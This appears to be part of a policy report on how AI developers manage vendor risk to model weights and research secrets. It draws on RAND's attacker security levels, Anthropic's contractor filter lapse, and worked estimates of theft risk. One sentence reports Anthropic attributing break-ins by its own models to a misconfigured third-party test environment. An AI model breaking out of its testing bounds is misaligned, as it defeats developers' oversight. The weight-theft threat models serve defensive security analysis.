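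Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls the company put in place for a new model, including limits on the data that can leave its systems and two-person approval for access to weights. OpenAI tells its business customers that it follows industry best practices for vendor risk and assesses vendors' security. That statement is about customers' data, and OpenAI doesn't say how many vendors it has assessed or rejected.

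Outside checks on Anthropic are narrow. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but it specifies that the review does not cover substantive outcomes. It must also have an outside expert review its Risk Reports, its assessments of its models' dangers, but only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. It had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

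The failure in that headline was partly one of vendor vetting. Around 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms on which contractors write prompts and judge responses. Vendors screened these people, but Anthropic later found that many of the vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled of the weapon-makers it plans for. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

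For eleven months, the filters that stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. Anthropic then had a model search all the contractors' messages, and its staff read the most worrying conversations that were not part of deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and nobody had taken weights. But Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February Risk Report, where it rated the risk from its models as very low. It now thinks the rating should have been low.

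A review of procedures could easily have missed this too, since no procedure covered the platforms as a risk. Anthropic wrote that, in its view, the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

How much a vendor program can help depends on who is trying to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, sorted attackers into five groups and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attacks by the corresponding group.

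| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organizations, mostly state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
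| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A SOC 2 report doesn't rate vendors on this scale, so the customer often can't tell whether a vendor could withstand a criminal gang or could barely withstand an amateur.

The RAND researchers include attacks through vendors among their 38 ways of stealing weights. A thief could tamper with equipment or services the developer buys or outside code it builds on, or steal information from a vendor that holds it. But their main recommendations mostly concern the developer's own systems. They want developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and use hardware that protects them even while the model is running. These measures reduce reach, in the terms of the earlier model.

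Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's security levels in their safety frameworks. Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 once a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its February Risk Report used a lower threshold, a model that could "significantly help" such efforts. Anthropic raised the threshold in May. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so by Anthropic's reading the SL4 recommendation does not yet apply to them on the basis of chemical or biological weapons risk.

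Anthropic built its current protections to a lower standard, ASL-3. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that this standard has to stop. That presumably also excludes a vendor's employee who has legitimate access and secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. Vetting the employee's firm is one of the few defenses left, and the experience with the 50,000 contractors is not encouraging.

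### Why the evidence carries over only in part

Most studies of vendor breaches concern personal data that many vendors hold and that criminals steal for money. Model weights and research secrets differ from this data in several ways that matter for vendor programs.

| | Personal data | Research secrets | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Spread over many vendors | Scattered among contractors, software tools and outside testers | A few very large files |
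| What a thief needs | Many records | Sometimes a single paragraph | Nearly the whole set |
| Likely thief | Criminals | Rivals, criminals or states | Possibly a state |
| After the theft | Victims can replace passwords and cards, but not birth dates | Rivals can't unlearn them, but they go out of date | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Public record | Breach notices | Almost none | Almost none |

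The most important difference between this evidence and the theft of model weights is probably the attacker. The evidence for the British certificate, for example, comes from common internet attacks and small firms' insurance claims. Criminals who fail at one firm can try another, so a modest improvement in a firm's security may be enough to send them elsewhere. A state that wants a particular developer's weights can't switch to another firm, but it can look for the weakest of that developer's vendors, and improving the others won't stop it.

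Notification clauses also help less with stolen model weights than with stolen credentials. After the Drift thefts, even late notice helped Cloudflare because it could replace its stolen tokens. A developer cannot undo the copying of its weights, even if it learns of the theft a day later. The thief could run the model without the developer's filters, and Anthropic thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly use further training to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had deliberately removed.

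The size of the weights helps the defender. In a hypothetical example, a model's weights fill one terabyte and the developer limits outbound data from the systems that store them to one megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take more than eleven days, during which somebody might notice. A 100-kilobyte memo on how the developer trained the model would take a tenth of a second. Limits on outbound data can therefore protect weights from a compromised vendor tool but do almost nothing for research secrets.

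Research secrets can leak through people and tools with no access to the weights. Contractors who write training data learn what the developer is trying to improve, and a coding tool may see the developer's source code. Outside testers also add risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by its models to a misconfigured test environment that a third party ran. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. This should make its safety claims easier to check, but it will also give more outsiders access to its secrets.

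Anthropic says leaks of its intellectual property might help other developers build powerful models sooner, perhaps without similar safeguards. A public breach count would miss this harm because no law requires a company to notify its customers when a competitor learns a training method.

Evidence about how specific controls work carries over best to protecting AI weights and research. The IP address restrictions that protected Okta would have worked just as well if the account had contained research instead of sales records. But a state attacker might get around them by working from inside the vendor's cloud, so an AI developer would probably have to combine them with other controls.

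### Ten vendors that can reach the weights

The earlier model multiplies each vendor's yearly chance of compromise by its reach and adds up the results. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten vendors have some path to a developer's weights, such as the cloud company that runs the servers, makers of the software on them, and firms whose staff maintain them. Each vendor has a 5% chance per year of being compromised by criminals, or 30% if a state is trying. In either case, there is a 2% chance that the compromise leads to the theft of the weights.

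Assume also that assessing a vendor makes criminals 25% less likely to compromise it, as in the earlier example, but makes a state only 5% less likely to do so.

| Measure | Expected thefts per year, criminals | Expected thefts per year, a state |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Assess all ten vendors | 0.0075 | 0.057 |
| Keep only four of the vendors | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Cut reach from 2% to 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.012 |
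| Keep four vendors and cut reach | 0.0008 | 0.0048 |

A single theft can lose the weights for good, so the developer should care about the chance of any theft while the model remains dangerous or valuable. Over three years, a determined state would have about a 17% chance of stealing the weights if the developer had no vendor risk program, and 16% if it assessed every vendor. Limiting what vendors can reach would lower the chance to about 4%.

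If the state has a 30% chance of getting into each of the ten vendors in a year, it has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Even if assessments somehow halved its chance at every vendor, it would still have an 80% chance. A developer that takes this threat seriously has to assume that a state is already inside one of its vendors and ask how far the state could get from there.

This argument depends on the developer being able to reduce reach, which is hardest for the company that hosts its servers. Suppose the host has a reach of 10% and the other nine vendors have 10% among them. The total against a state is still 0.060, but dropping the other nine would only halve it. If the developer cannot limit the host's reach, the remaining risk depends on how well the host defends itself. Moving to a host that a state would have a 15% chance of compromising, instead of 30%, would cut the remaining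 0.030 to 0.015. Careful assessment is most useful in this case, because the developer is looking closely at one vendor before making a choice. It would need to examine the host's logs, staff access and hardware, because it would learn little from a questionnaire.

A developer could instead build its own data centers, as Anthropic is doing, but it would still have vendors, because builders, equipment makers and maintenance firms would replace some of the cloud company's staff. Anthropic added data center security goals in October because its own construction is growing.

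Isolating a network from the outside is the most direct way to limit the reach of tampered software, because the software can't easily send weights out. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the matching physical security in place because it had prioritized other work.

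Nobody outside the developer could judge these measures by counting thefts. In this example, a developer with no program would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a criminal theft. The developer may also never learn of a theft, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place.

### Three hundred vendors with research or staff data

Suppose the same developer has 300 other vendors that hold its data but have no path to the weights. Sixty of them hold research material, and a compromise at one of these has a 50% chance of exposing it. The other 240 hold staff or business data, and a compromise at one of these has a 25% chance of exposing it. Each vendor has a 3% chance of being compromised each year, usually by criminals.

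| Measure | Research leaks per year | Staff and business data leaks per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| Assess the 60 research vendors | 0.68 | 1.80 | 2.48 |
| Assess all 300 vendors | 0.68 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Drop 100 of the 240 other vendors | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| Halve the reach of all 300 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

For research, halving reach still has the largest effect, but assessment looks much better than it did for weights. The attackers are mostly criminals, whom ordinary controls can stop. Research also leaks a piece at a time, so preventing a quarter of the leaks prevents close to a quarter of the harm, whereas a developer that only delays the theft of its weights may still lose everything. Assessing only the 60 research vendors achieves the full reduction in research leaks with a fifth of the work.

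A developer that looks only at total leaks can overestimate how much dropping vendors protects its research. Closing 100 unneeded accounts for travel booking and event planning prevents more leaks than assessing the research vendors, but it does not make any research safer.

To protect research, a developer may gain the most from limiting what each vendor knows. If five data vendors each know a whole training method, and each has a 1.5% yearly chance of leaking it, there is a 7% chance per year that at least one does. If each knows only a fifth of the method, a thief must steal from all five to get the whole, which is very unlikely unless they share the same weakness. Some fragments would still be useful alone, and working with five vendors that can't see the whole task would slow the research. OpenAI's rule against staff working for two AI labs at once addresses a simpler risk, that a contractor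 carries an idea from one lab to another.

The developer could not confirm any of these savings from its own record. Detecting a fall in vendors' yearly chance of compromise from 3% to 2.25% would take about 7,100 vendors in each group. Several developers could pool their records and, since they share many vendors, assess those vendors jointly. A large pool would make it easier to measure whether assessments lead vendors to fix weaknesses, which requires far fewer vendors.

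### Whether vendor programs should count toward a safety claim

Several organizations treat vendor programs as a necessary baseline. OpenAI (2026) calls the rules in its vendor code of conduct "minimum standards", and its data protection terms require vendors to meet at least the 2025 security measures. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chains, lists security terms in contracts as an ordinary control under *G.3 Manage suppliers* and applies them to purchased AI models as well as software. US bank regulators take a similar view of vendors in general.

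The best argument for this position is that a developer can't limit a vendor's access without first knowing that the vendor exists and what it can reach. Contracts also give the developer things it can't get by configuring its own systems, such as a vendor's support for the kind of address restrictions that protected Okta. Without a program, a developer would learn which vendors lack this feature only when it tried to use it. OpenAI's terms give it access to vendors' logs, which it would need after a compromise to find out what the attackers took.

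On the opposing view, a developer should run a third-party risk management program but not count it as evidence that its weights are safe. None of the developers has publicly adopted that position, but some of Anthropic's statements support it. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that theft of weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That argument needs strong evidence, and no study has measured how much vendor assessments reduce breaches of any kind, let alone thefts by states. Anthropic also compares security to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and thoroughly vetting nine vendors gives little assurance if a tenth, less carefully vetted, can reach the weights. Anthropic adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

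Overestimating how much vendor assessments reduce risk can lead a developer to skip stronger protections. In the ten-vendor example, suppose a developer wants at most 0.03 expected thefts by a state per year and starts at 0.06. If it assumes that its assessments halve the chance of compromise, it appears to meet the target and sees no need to isolate the weights. But if the assessments cut the chance by only 5%, the expected figure is 0.057, almost twice the target. A developer that assumed no reduction from assessments would have gone on to limit vendors' access to the weights.

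A developer that can't avoid relying on a cloud host has to make some argument about that host's security, which it can't do if no evidence counts. It could reasonably count specific findings that it or an independent expert has verified, for example that the host's staff cannot read the memory of the machines running the model. It should not count the vendor's certificate or questionnaire answers. For research and staff data, where nobody claims perfect safety and ordinary criminals do much of the damage, some credit for vendor assessment is easier to defend, though how much is still a guess.

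Developers could earn credit by testing reach directly, giving hired attackers a vendor's real login or a tampered update and seeing whether they get to the weights. Anthropic planned in 2024 to simulate attacks through the software supply chain, but it has published no results that would let outsiders estimate reach. A small test would prove little. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.4%, the figure in the example above, would take about 750 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, hired testers may not try what a state would.
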